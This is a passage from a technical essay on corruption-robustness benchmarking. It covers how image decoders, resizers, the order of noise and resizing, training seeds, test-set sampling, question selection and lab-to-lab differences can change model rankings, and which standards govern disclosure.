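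All four decoder inversions end with gaps below 0.15 points, too small to mean much. Five of the eight resizer inversions involve EfficientNets. For example, EfficientNet-B0 leads ResNet-50 by 0.4 points in the original test but trails it by 0.5 after the average resizing loss. This may be related to input size, since EfficientNets were the only family that didn't take 224-pixel images. The changes can be bigger with individual resizers than on average. With the worst single resizer, EfficientNet-B0 loses 3.8 points and ResNet-50 only 1.7.

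Colour conversion gives the cleanest comparison because the result comes from a single conversion instead of an average over several. The researchers used Huawei software to convert each picture to a brightness-and-colour format and back. The transformers lost 0.5 to 1.2 points, and the other networks lost less than 0.3. Swin-Base, a transformer, went from 0.1 points ahead of EfficientNet-B4 to 0.7 points behind.

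SysNoise also tested some of the training methods that do well on ImageNet-C, including AugMix and DeepAugment. ResNet-50 networks trained with these methods lost less accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 when the decoder changed, but more when the resizer changed. A new resizer could therefore narrow their lead. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when either the decoder or the resizer changed, and this conflicts with the ImageNet-S result. The two papers use different networks and measures. ImageNet-S measures the spread across resizers, while SysNoise measures the drop from the training setup.

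Both sets of rankings come from clean images. Neither paper measures how the same software changes would affect rankings on corrupted images, where the resizer also determines how much of the corruption remains.

### An audit of image-scaling libraries

Shocher's October 2026 paper checks whether common libraries are self-consistent when resizing images. Each of 50 photographs was reduced from 2,047 to 255 pixels square, both directly and in up to five steps. A consistent method would give the same picture either way. The main run used Pillow 11.3.0, OpenCV 5.0.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, JAX 0.4.30 and scikit-image 0.24.0.

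The exact rates below measure how often a classifier's top prediction differed between the direct route and the five-step route. They come from a second run with Pillow 9.4.0, OpenCV 4.13.0 and scikit-image 0.20.0.

| Library and method | ResNet-18 (%) | MobileNetV3-Small (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| scikit-image linear | 15.3 | 26.7 |
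| OpenCV area | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenCV Lanczos | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| scikit-image cubic | 34.0 | 44.0 |

Antialiasing alone doesn't guarantee consistency, since scikit-image blurs before shrinking and still has the highest rates in the table.

Shocher calls the result "path stability, not accuracy". The photographs had no labels, so a changed answer may have gone from wrong to right. As a control, Shocher added random noise of the same size as the difference between the two routes, and it often changed at least as many answers. With OpenCV's bicubic method, for example, the noise changed 39.3% of ResNet-18's answers and the extra steps changed 28.7%. The classifiers therefore seem sensitive to almost any change of that size. The audit also compares each library only with itself, and it uses an eightfold reduction, which is larger than most ImageNet photographs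 need. The result is a reason to record the library and its version, but it can't show that the choice of library reverses a ranking.

### Noise before or after shrinking

A tester who corrupts images has to decide whether to do it before or after resizing. Suppose the noise is independent in each pixel, with standard deviation s, and the software halves the image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block:

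```
variance of the average = (s^2 + s^2 + s^2 + s^2) / 4^2 = s^2 / 4
standard deviation      = s / 2
```

The reduction halves the standard deviation of noise added before it, but not of noise added after it. Applying this to the five Gaussian noise levels in YAMLE's code shows the size of the effect. This calculation ignores the clipping of values that noise pushes below black or above white.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
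|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added after shrinking | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise added before shrinking | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Level 5 noise added before an image is shrunk is about as strong as level 3 noise added afterward. Two tests could therefore use the same code and severity levels but give models images with quite different amounts of noise.

This is enough to reverse a ranking. The two invented models from earlier have accuracies of 90 − 60x and 80 − 40x at corruption strength x. Suppose x is proportional to the noise's standard deviation. Adding noise of x = 0.8 after shrinking the image gives 42% for model A and 48% for model B. If the same noise is added before the image is shrunk twofold, its strength falls to 0.4 and A leads by 66% to 64%.

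The resizing kernel also affects how much noise remains. Nearest-neighbour keeps one pixel from each block, with all its noise. When each side is reduced fourfold, a fixed-width bilinear kernel averages four pixels and halves the noise, while averaging all 16 pixels in each block cuts it to a quarter.

The order of corruption and resizing affects other corruptions differently. A uniform brightness change gives the same result before or after resizing, apart from clipping, but a blur eight pixels wide shrinks to four pixels if the image is then reduced to half its width and height. Changing the order therefore changes how severe the corruptions are relative to each other, and so how much each one influences an average score.

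Real sensor noise arises before resizing, so adding noise before resizing is more realistic for a user whose camera takes large pictures. But the noise strength in the model's input then depends on the size of each photograph, because larger ones shrink more. Adding noise after resizing gives every image the same noise strength, which makes the test easier to control.

### Each model's own preprocessing or a common one

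Preprocessing for classifiers often includes a centre crop, which keeps the middle 87.5% of the width and height. Dakkak and colleagues state that leaving it out changes top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose first answer is correct) by 1.45 to 7.5 points. Their own table shows smaller losses for its six models, from 0.14 points for Inception-v3 to 2.01 for MobileNet, and these figures are safer to use. The only change in ranking is that MobileNet falls from 0.04 points ahead of VGG16 to 0.45 behind without the crop.

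Swapping the red and blue channels in the images lowers the same models' scores by 11 to 14 points, but again reverses the order of only one pair, two versions of ResNet-50 whose scores differ by 0.14 points after the swap.

Models also differ by design in the image size they take and in where preprocessing happens. Some preprocess images internally, such as an object detector in *MLModelScope* that has resizing built in. Many vision-language models accept images of almost any size and shrink or divide them in their own code.

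The order of resizing and corruption affects how much corruption a model receives, and neither order makes the test equal in every respect for models with different input sizes. If a noisy photograph 896 pixels wide is resized by averaging whole blocks, a model that takes 224 pixels gets a quarter of the original noise per pixel, and one that takes 448 gets half. Adding the noise after resizing gives both models the same noise per pixel, but the 448-pixel model has four times as many pixels over which to average it out. A blur of fixed pixel width applied after resizing is also half as wide relative to the 448-pixel picture.

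Using one resizer for every model gives them all the same pixels, but it favours the models trained with that resizer. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* demonstrates this in another experiment, which trained ResNet-50 several times and changed only the resizing method. The table shows the accuracy of two of these networks, in percent.

| Resizer used for the test | Trained with Pillow bilinear | Trained with OpenCV bilinear |
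|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Each network's own | 76.6 | 76.7 |

When both networks are tested with the same resizer, the one trained with it scores higher, by 0.7 points for one resizer and 1.3 for the other. When each is tested with the resizer from its own training, they are practically tied. Testing both with either resizer would have made one training method look better, when the difference came only from whether the test resizer matched the one used in training.

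A model doesn't always do best with the preprocessing it was trained with. The network trained with OpenCV's bicubic resizing gets 74.8% on images resized that way and 76.5% on images resized with Pillow's bicubic method. Its results are within 0.16 points of the Pillow-bicubic network's on every test, so the researchers may have mixed up the training images.

Testing each model with its own preprocessing also has a drawback for researchers. A model whose resizer averages away more noise gets credit for robustness that comes from the resizer. That is fair when choosing a complete system but misleading when comparing training methods, for which it is better to train and test all the networks with the same resizer.

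To choose between finished models, I would corrupt the original photograph once and then let each model's own software prepare it, so that all the models start from the same damaged picture. If the models will run on a device that fixes the decoder or resizer, such as a camera with a built-in chip, it is more realistic to test them all with that decoder or resizer. Training on a random mixture of resizers helps in that case. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six resizing methods, whereas the network trained only with Pillow's bilinear method ranged from 72.1% to 76.6%.

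## Random seeds and the sample of test images

Two testers can agree on every choice described so far, from the list of corruptions to the resizing software, and still rank the same training methods differently by chance. Chance enters a corruption test in three places:

- the corruption: the software draws random numbers, for instance for the noise in each picture
- the training: a network starts from random weights and sees its training images in a random order, often with random alterations
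- the test images: another collection of pictures from the same source would give slightly different scores

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If testers fix the corruption's seed or download ready-made files, they test every model on the same noise, and anyone can reproduce the score. Downloading a trained model fixes the training run, and using a fixed list of photographs fixes the test sample. But each of these choices selects one outcome from many without measuring how much the outcomes vary. Giving two training methods the same seed doesn't help much either, because they use the random numbers for different things.

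*VLM-RobustBench* uses one seeded draw of each corruption and concludes that cases where a milder corruption does more harm reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance". The fixed seeds don't support this conclusion, because they guarantee only that the same cases will reappear with the same questions and the same draw. On MMMU-Pro, a corruption at the lowest severity level turned about 11 of the 532 answers from right to wrong and about 9 from wrong to right, on average over the nine models. Another draw or another set of questions could easily turn this net loss of two questions into a gain.

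The random draw of the corruption affects a model's score less as the number of images grows. Suppose a model's answer depends on the exact noise for one question in ten, and it gets those questions right half the time. A new draw would then typically move its score by 0.5 points on 869 questions, but by 0.07 points on the 50,000 images of ImageNet.

The two reasoning models in *VLM-RobustBench* add another draw, because they choose their words partly at random. The researchers fixed that seed as well.

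### Fifty networks from one recipe

The training seed can matter far more. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same procedure but different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times from the same starting point. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between runs. All corrupted images are at severity level 5.

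| Test images | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

The ResNet-50 networks score almost the same on clean images, but their scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of all pairs of runs differ by more than 3.4 points on pixelation, even though they use the same recipe. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images accounts for only about 0.2 points, so it can't explain these differences.

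D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and do equally well on ordinary test images, and the training procedure doesn't determine which of them it produces. Some of these networks happen to be more accurate on pixelated images than others.

A developer can't easily use clean accuracy to pick out the lucky run, because it was only weakly correlated with accuracy on each corruption, and every 95% interval for the correlations included zero. With 50 networks those intervals are wide, so a modest correlation remains possible. Correlations between corruptions were also weak. Averaging over corruptions should therefore reduce the spread between runs, because a run that is lucky on pixelation may be unlucky on contrast. If the four corruptions in the table vary independently, their average has a spread of about 0.7 points for ResNet-50.

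Mintun and colleagues report spreads of that size for the whole of ImageNet-C. AugMix (49.2% ± 0.7) and Patch Gaussian (49.3% ± 0.2) are nearly tied over five runs. If someone trained each method only once, Patch Gaussian would come out ahead about 45% of the time. Averaging five runs reduces the uncertainty of the difference to about 0.3 points, which is still three times the difference. AugMix's 4.2-point lead on ImageNet-C-bar has an uncertainty of only 0.2 points, so training seeds can't account for it.

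Five runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. AugMix's 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0.

Some more recent papers include repeated runs. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, tested a training schedule that inserts an epoch of noisy images between epochs of clean ones, and ran every method with five seeds. Four of their 15 ways to train a ResNet-50 have an ImageNet-C mCE between 88.0 and 88.3, with standard errors of 0.2 or 0.3, so the order of those four is unsettled. The best method, AugMix with interleaved impulse noise, scores 82.0, and AugMix with interleaved Gaussian noise scores 82.3. Each has a standard error of 0.1, so the difference between them is about twice its uncertainty. Both are clearly better than ordinary training, which scores 89.1.

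These ± figures are standard errors, unlike those of Mintun and colleagues. A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average, and with five runs it is less than half the spread between single runs, so comparing the two sets of figures directly would make the newer results seem much less variable than they are. Wiemann and colleagues also started their ImageNet experiments from pretrained networks, so the seeds vary only the fine-tuning. The BiT results suggest that fine-tuning alone can still produce large differences on some corruptions.

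### What 869 questions can resolve

For finished models that anyone can download, the training run is fixed and the sample of test images becomes the main source of chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is:

```
standard error = sqrt( p * (1 - p) / n )
```

In *VLM-RobustBench*, the binomial standard error is 1.1 points for 88.4% accuracy on the 869 MMBench questions and 2.1 points for 42% accuracy on the 532 MMMU-Pro questions. One MMBench question counts for 0.12 points, so the 0.1-point difference in clean accuracy between Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B is a single question.

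The researchers drew the 869 questions from MMBench's 4,329, taking the same share from each category. If we only want to know how the models would do on all of MMBench, the sampling error is about a tenth smaller, since the sample already includes a fifth of the questions. Testing 133 corrupted settings produces 115,577 answers per model but doesn't reduce the sampling error much, because every setting uses the same 869 questions, and a sample that happens to favor one model favors it in most settings.

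### Comparing two models question by question

A standard error of 1.1 points for each model suggests one of about 1.5 for the difference between two. That is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions, because an easy question is usually easy for both and a hard one hard for both. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Here is an invented result for two models:

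| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 744 | 36 |
| A wrong | 16 | 73 |

A gets 780 questions right and B gets 760, a difference of 2.3 points. Write a for the 36 questions that only A answers correctly, b for the 16 that only B does, and n for all 869:

```
difference     = (a - b) / n
standard error = sqrt( a + b - (a - b)^2 / n ) / n
```

A's lead has a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.9 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples gives an interval from −0.7 to 5.3, which would not settle which model is better. Pairing narrows the interval because the models disagree on only 52 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 176, and pairing would not narrow it.

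The same method shows whether a surprising result needs an explanation. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Bench-C, a corruption test of 849 multiple-choice questions for vision-language models. They list 28 cases in which the mildest level of a corruption made a model more accurate, and argue that the gains are illusory because the models' confidence mostly got worse. A simpler reason to doubt the gains is that they are within sampling error. For example, mild elastic distortion turned 69 of Falcon2-VLM's wrong answers into right ones and 66 right ones into wrong ones, a gain of 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.4. The strongest of the 28 gains is Falcon2-VLM's on brightness, with 40 answers gained and 29 lost, and it is only 1.3 times its standard error.

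Evaluating two models on the same test images makes the comparison between those models more precise, but not the comparison between their training methods, because a new training run could still change either model.

### A range for each rank

Resampling turns these uncertainties into a range for each model's rank. For a sample of test questions it works like this:

1. Draw 869 questions at random from the 869, with repeats allowed. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
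2. Keep all the models' answers to each drawn question, in all corrupted settings, so that the comparison stays paired.
3. Recalculate every model's score, including the reference model's errors, and rank the models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

Comparisons of training methods depend on the sample of training runs as well as the sample of test images. For the five methods with repeated runs, the averages and spreads from Mintun and colleagues allow a simplified analysis. It estimates the uncertainty of each average as its spread divided by the square root of five, and ignores the much smaller uncertainty from the images.

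| Training method | Rank on ImageNet-C | Rank on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1–2 | 1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 1–2 | 4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 3 | 2–3 |
| AutoAugment | 4 | 2–3 |
| Baseline | 5 | 5 |

Patch Gaussian's fall passes this check because its two ranges don't overlap. The order of Stylized-ImageNet and AutoAugment on ImageNet-C-bar is not reliable, since repeating the whole experiment would reverse it about three times in ten.

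A proper calculation for *VLM-RobustBench* needs the individual answers, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. Qwen3-VL-4B, Molmo2-8B and Molmo2-4B rank third to fifth by mCE, with average accuracies of about 86.5%, 86.3% and 86.1% on corrupted MMBench images. If these models disagree about as often as A and B in the invented table, each gap is a quarter to a third of its standard error, so the three are practically tied. Qwen3-VL-30B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by about 1.3 points, or 1.6 standard errors. It would stay first however the categories were weighted, but might lose first place with another sample of questions.

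### Choosing the questions that separate models

A tester could try to choose better questions instead of collecting more, as Sui and colleagues do in Bench-C. They argue that most questions in existing tests get the same answer from nearly every model under nearly every corruption, and that these questions hide real differences in robustness.

They started from a balanced pool of about 4,000 questions out of six existing benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five levels. Three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered all of them. For each question, corruption and small model, a formula measures how much the answer wavers across the five levels:

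```
wavering = (1 - sum over options of share^2) / (1 - 1/K)
```

K is the number of answer options, and "share" is the fraction of severity levels at which the model picked a given option. With four options, a model that gives the same answer at all five levels scores 0. A model that answers A three times and B twice scores (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75, or 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged this score over the corruptions and the three models and discarded every question with an average of 0. From the rest, they kept the 849 questions that ranked highest on a combination of how much the answers varied and how varied the content was.

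The argument about concealment is half right. Questions that every model answers in the same way at every level add nothing to any model's loss of accuracy, so removing them multiplies all the losses by the same factor. This makes the gaps look larger but doesn't change the ranking by loss or make it more certain. In the invented table, removing the 817 questions on which A and B are both right or both wrong raises A's lead from 2.3 to 38 points, but it also raises the standard error from 0.8 to 13. The real benefit is that a shorter test takes less computation.

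Selecting questions by how certain models behave makes the test depend on those models. Bench-C partly avoids this problem, because none of its three selectors is among the 13 models it ranks, and its formula favours questions on which their answers waver, whether those answers are right or wrong. But all three selectors are small. If they always get a question wrong, the filter discards it, even when it would reveal a much larger model's weakness because that model answers correctly on the clean picture and incorrectly in fog. The remaining questions are near the limit of the small models' ability. Sui and colleagues also use the wavering score as a weight in the final averages, so the selectors influence the result twice.

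The ranking alone doesn't show how much the selection of questions matters. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest clean accuracy of the 13 models on the selected questions (66.7%) and the largest loss (11.5 points), while Emu3-Chat has the lowest accuracy (35.2%) and one of the smallest losses (4.1). Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models may rely on fine visual detail that corruption destroys. Qwen2.5-VL also has the most accuracy to lose, and it still scores highest on the corrupted pictures, at about 55%. The selection could strengthen or weaken this pattern. A direct test would rank the 13 models on all 4,000 questions, then on subsets chosen by other selectors, including large ones. If the rankings agree, the objection is much weaker.

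Selection also leaves fewer test questions. The two smallest losses in Bench-C, those of Falcon2-VLM and Emu3-Chat, differ by 0.1 points, or about one question out of 849.

### How well two samples should agree

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that mix text and numbers, derives how similar two rankings of the same models should be when each is based on a separate sample. Its samples consist of data sets, but the derivation also applies to two testers who use the same models, corruptions and formula on separate samples of images.

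Take one pair of models and let q be the probability that a sample puts them in their true order, meaning the order that an unlimited sample would give. Against the true ranking, the pair adds +1 to the count in Kendall's tau with probability q and −1 otherwise, so it contributes 2q − 1 on average. Against a second independent sample it contributes the square of that, because both samples can be wrong. The expected tau is the average over all pairs:

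```
expected tau, sample against truth   = average over pairs of (2q - 1)
expected tau, sample against sample  = average over pairs of (2q - 1)^2
```

The probability q depends on the true gap between the two models, divided by the standard error of their paired difference:

| Gap divided by standard error | q | Contribution against the truth | Contribution against a second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
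| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A ranking in which most neighbours are one standard error apart will look quite unstable when someone repeats the test, even if nobody made a mistake. The original ranking is usually closer to the true ranking than it is to the repeat, because the differences between the two tests include the sampling errors of both.

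The researchers checked the theory by splitting their 108 data sets into separate groups. The rankings from two groups of 54 had an average tau of about 0.86, so 7% of the pairs were in opposite order. Extrapolating to two benchmarks of 108 gives about 0.90, and comparing one benchmark of 108 with the true ranking gives about 0.93. A tester can do the same with images by repeatedly splitting the test set in half at random and comparing the two rankings.

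The derivation assumes that the samples come independently from one population and that the average differences follow a bell curve. The first assumption can fail, for instance if many test images come from the same few cameras. The second is safe with thousands of images. The theory also does not cover the choice of corruptions, which testers pick deliberately, so a tau of 0.99 between two halves of ImageNet-C would not be evidence that the ranking holds for a different list of corruptions.

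Identifying the best model usually takes fewer data sets than settling the full ranking. The full ranking requires separating the closest pair of models anywhere in the table, while identifying the winner only requires separating it from its rivals. Two models are close when the average gap between them is small relative to the standard deviation of that gap across data sets. If the ratio of gap to standard deviation is twice as large for the winner and its closest rival as for the closest pair further down, identifying the winner takes about a quarter of the data needed for the full ranking.

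A lower-ranked model can be more likely than the runner-up to beat the winner by chance, if its difference from the winner varies more. *STRABLE* gives the example of one model that trails by 0.05 and has similar strengths to the winner, and another that trails by 0.20 but whose difference from the winner varies five times as much. Dividing the second gap by five gives 0.04, which is less than 0.05, so the second model is more likely to come out ahead.

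## What must be fixed and disclosed for two tests to be comparable

When a second laboratory repeats a corruption test, its results can differ for reasons other than chance, because it has its own software, machines and habits. Measurement scientists face the same problem when two laboratories weigh the same sample, and they have separate terms for variation within one laboratory and variation between laboratories.

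### Repeatability and reproducibility

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one where the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same. The tester repeats the measurement on the same or similar objects within a short time. A reproducibility condition allows different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may follow different procedures. JCGM adds that a specification should list which conditions changed and which didn't, as far as practical.

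A corruption test measures a trained model and gives it a score. Under repeatability conditions, the same script is run again on the same machine, with the same model and images. If the seeds are fixed, the score should barely change, but that gives no information about the score another laboratory would get.

A test is run under reproducibility conditions when someone else downloads the model, installs a different image library and rebuilds the corruptions from the published description. Machine-learning researchers often say they have "reproduced" a result when they have rerun the original code, which in JCGM's terms is closer to a check of repeatability.

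According to the International Organization for Standardization's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions, with intermediate cases in which only some factors change. The ImageNet-S experiments were intermediate, since the researchers changed the decoder or the resizer and kept everything else the same. Changing the whole laboratory gives the total variation without explaining it, whereas changing one factor identifies a cause.

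ISO also distinguishes precision, how closely results agree with each other, from trueness, how close their average is to a true or accepted value. Trueness hardly applies to a corruption test, because a model has no true mCE apart from the list of corruptions, their weights and the images that define the score. Where theory provides no true value, ISO accepts one that a scientific group has agreed on. The released ImageNet-C files play a similar role by convention. Two laboratories that use them may get identical scores, but those scores may still be poor predictors of how a model performs on foggy roads.

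### Comparing scores and comparing rankings

ISO's basic model of a measurement adds up a general mean, a bias that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error. A test of several models needs one more term:

```
score(f, lab) = m(f) + B(lab) + C(f, lab) + e
```

Here m(f) is model f's average over all laboratories, B is the shift a laboratory gives to every model, C is the extra shift it gives to model f, and e is the random error. An invented example with three models and three laboratories illustrates each term. The cells give mCE, so lower is better.

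| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| Model C | 64 | 66 | 66 |

Lab 2 gives A and B four points more than Lab 1 does, but A leads B by exactly three points in both labs, because the shift B(lab) cancels when a laboratory compares its own scores. Model C gets only two points more in Lab 2, so it overtakes B there. C has the most reproducible score of the three models, with a range of two points, but the ranks of B and C aren't reproducible.

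Comparing scores across laboratories is riskier than comparing them within one. A beats C by at least two points in all three laboratories, but if Lab 1 had tested only C and Lab 2 only A, both would have reported 64, and A and C would have appeared tied.

For single results from two different laboratories, the usual allowance comes from the standard deviation between laboratories:

```
critical difference (95%) = 1.96 * sqrt(2) * standard deviation
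```

Model A's three scores have a standard deviation of 2, which gives a critical difference of about 5.5 points. Any smaller gap between two laboratories' scores could be due to differences between the laboratories. Comparing rankings requires the standard deviation, across laboratories, of the difference between two models' scores. In the table, that is 0 for A and B and about 1.2 for B and C. ISO's standard covers only methods that produce a single value on a continuous scale, so its formulas apply to scores and differences between scores, but not to ranks.

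The way to estimate these quantities is a laboratory intercomparison, in which several laboratories measure identical items by the same written method. Corruption tests are well suited to this because every laboratory can receive an exact copy of a trained model, whereas a chemical sample may spoil or differ between bottles. Published scores for "ResNet-50" are no substitute, since laboratories often train their own copies, which mixes differences in training with differences in testing. An intercomparison also needs more than three participants, because a standard deviation of 2 from three laboratories is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1 to about 12.

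### Frozen files, pinned code or a written specification

A tester who wants others to repeat a test can publish the corrupted images, the code that makes them, or a description precise enough for others to write their own code.

Published image files work best when many groups want to compare models on one task, at one image size, over several years. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same images by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files that change if the files do.

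The main weakness of distributing corrupted images as files is that developers can tune their models to them, for example by trying twenty augmentation schemes and keeping the one that scores best. Holding corruptions out prevents this only until someone publishes them. Files also fix one random draw, one image size and one form of compression. Each laboratory still chooses a decoder and perhaps a resizer, and in ImageNet-S a change of decoder alone moved accuracy by up to two points. Distributing raw arrays at the model's input size removes this variation, but only for models that take that size.

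Pinned code means publishing the program with the exact version of every library it uses. It suits a tester who has different photographs, needs another image size, or wants new random noise for every evaluation. A developer can still train on the same kinds of corruption, but can't tune a model to one fixed set of images.

The weakness of code is that people change it when libraries change. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, the guide to robustness tests in an open-source object detection toolbox, describes how the developers adapted the ImageNet-C corruptions to greyscale images and images of any size. They also modified motion blur and snow to avoid depending on a library that runs only on Linux, but kept the same names.

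MMDetection also warns that results "may vary slightly" because the corruptions are random, but gives no figure. In its own table of results, five detectors with the same standard ResNet-50 backbone keep between 49.7% and 50.2% of their clean box score under corruption. Ranking those five by the share they keep requires knowing how much the results vary.

Publishing a random seed does not guarantee that two testers apply the same noise. The program draws its random numbers in sequence, so a tester who processes the images in another order, or skips a corruption, gives each image different noise. Calculating a separate seed for each image from its file name, the corruption and the severity level is more reliable. Even then, a new library version or a different processor may turn the same seed into different numbers. Archiving the whole software environment postpones this problem until the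 archive no longer runs on current machines.

A written specification describes the corruption independently of any program. It gives the type of damage, the parameters, the strength the corrupted images should have on a named metric, and a tolerance. This is the best method when testers can't share images, as with medical scans, or want to know whether a result depends on one program. If two teams write separate code from the same description and get the same ranking, the result is more convincing than if one team runs the other's script.

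For Gaussian noise, the strength follows directly from the parameter. Ignoring values that the noise pushes below black or above white, noise with standard deviation s on a scale from 0 to 1 has:

```
PSNR = 20 * log10( 1 / s )
```

A standard deviation of 0.1 gives 20 decibels, and a tolerance of half a decibel either way allows standard deviations from 0.094 to 0.106.

That leaves room for a different ranking. Take the two invented models with accuracies of 90 − 60x and 80 − 40x, and suppose a specification asks for a strength of x = 0.5, give or take 0.05. A laboratory at 0.45 measures 63% for A and 62% for B, while a laboratory at 0.55 measures 57% for A and 58% for B. Both have followed the specification. When accuracy falls in straight lines, the order is safe only if:

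```
|gap at the specified strength|  >  |difference between the slopes| * tolerance
```

The slopes differ by 20 points per unit of x, so a tolerance of 0.05 in x can change the gap by one point. That can't reverse the order at x = 0.4, where the gap is two points, but it can at x = 0.48, where the gap is 0.4 points. A tester can estimate the slopes from results at neighbouring severity levels, and then tighten the tolerance or report the two models as tied if the order could reverse.

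Two corruptions can also score the same on one metric but damage the image in different ways. Independent noise in every pixel and blotchy noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, have the same PSNR if their standard deviations are equal, but shrinking the image averages away much of the independent noise and less of the blotchy noise. The specification therefore has to describe how the damage varies from pixel to pixel, and a second metric such as LPIPS is a useful check.

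Becker and colleagues published a library called imdeg, which contains both corruption functions and tools for measuring corruption strength. They label each corruption by how it looks and by whether it arises in the environment, the sensor or lens, the camera's processing, or transmission. Motion, a badly focused lens and smoothing software all make an image look blurred, but a detector that copes with Gaussian blur may fail on other kinds. An entry that lists only "blur" therefore doesn't identify which kind was tested.

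These methods work best together. A tester can publish the specification, the code that implements it, and one frozen draw of the corrupted images with checksums. A laboratory that can't run the code can then write its own version and compare its images with the frozen ones before testing any model.

### One framework for many published models

Most readers compare scores from separate papers without seeing these details. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built a single test framework to address what they call inconsistent evaluation practices in the literature, and released its code.

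The survey's results come from two different procedures. For methods that improve robustness, such as AugMix and PixMix, the researchers collected scores from the original papers. For popular pretrained backbones, the general-purpose networks that developers adapt to their own tasks, they ran the tests themselves, covering models from early convolutional networks to recent transformers. These tests use ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC (which uses scene geometry to make effects such as fog more realistic) and ImageNet-P (short image sequences with gradually changing corruptions).

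Wang and colleagues concluded from their own runs that robustness doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data, and that large models gain very little robustness for their extra computation. Comparisons like this especially need a common framework, because if the results for small models came from one laboratory and those for large models from another, a difference of a few points between the laboratories could create or hide a trend.

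When one laboratory runs every backbone in the same framework, the backbone scores are comparable with each other. Their order may still depend on the framework's decoder, resizer and random draws, and only a second laboratory could show whether it does. The scores that the researchers collected from papers still contain the differences between laboratories that prompted the project, so ranking a method from that collection against a backbone from the common runs would be a mistake.

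Wang and colleagues subtract the clean error at every severity level in their relative corruption error, which removes the ambiguity in the original definition. They call the reference model only the "baseline" in both of their formulas, so anyone who uses the formulas still has to name the model.

### What standards ask testers to record

Standards could make this kind of disclosure routine. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029, with two published parts and one draft:

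- Part 1, from ISO/IEC (2021), is a published technical report with background on existing methods.
- Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), is a published standard on formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves over a whole region of inputs.
- Part 3, from ISO/IEC (2025), is a draft on statistical methods, which include corruption tests. ISO/IEC lists it as under development, with voting on the draft closed, so the text may still change.

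Part 3 contains the disclosure rules that matter here. In the language of standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft has these requirements:

- The tester documents the intended domain of use and its relevant attributes, and whether the test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it.
- The tester sets a threshold for acceptable results before the test and justifies it.
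- The tester documents and justifies the design of the data sets, and any division of the test into parts.
- The tester documents how the data came about, including "any tool, algorithm or other automated process involved in the selection, generation or transformation".

The last requirement, read generously, covers corruption software, resizers and decoders, but the draft doesn't mention version numbers or random seeds. The draft only recommends describing the corruptions' type, variability and intensity, although intensity determines many of the rankings in the earlier examples.

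Omitting the severity levels also affects pass/fail thresholds. In one of the draft's methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and model A's accuracy falls by 60x points at corruption strength x. If the severity levels have an average strength of 0.15, accuracy drops by 9 points and A passes. If the average is 0.2, it drops by 12 points and A fails. Two laboratories could therefore document the same threshold and tools but reach opposite verdicts, and readers couldn't see why.

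IEEE 3129, a standard in force since June 2023, is closer to ImageNet-C in subject. It provides test specifications and indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks on image recognition services (IEEE, 2023). Its public summary doesn't list reporting requirements, so a claim of conformity doesn't replace publishing the parameters.

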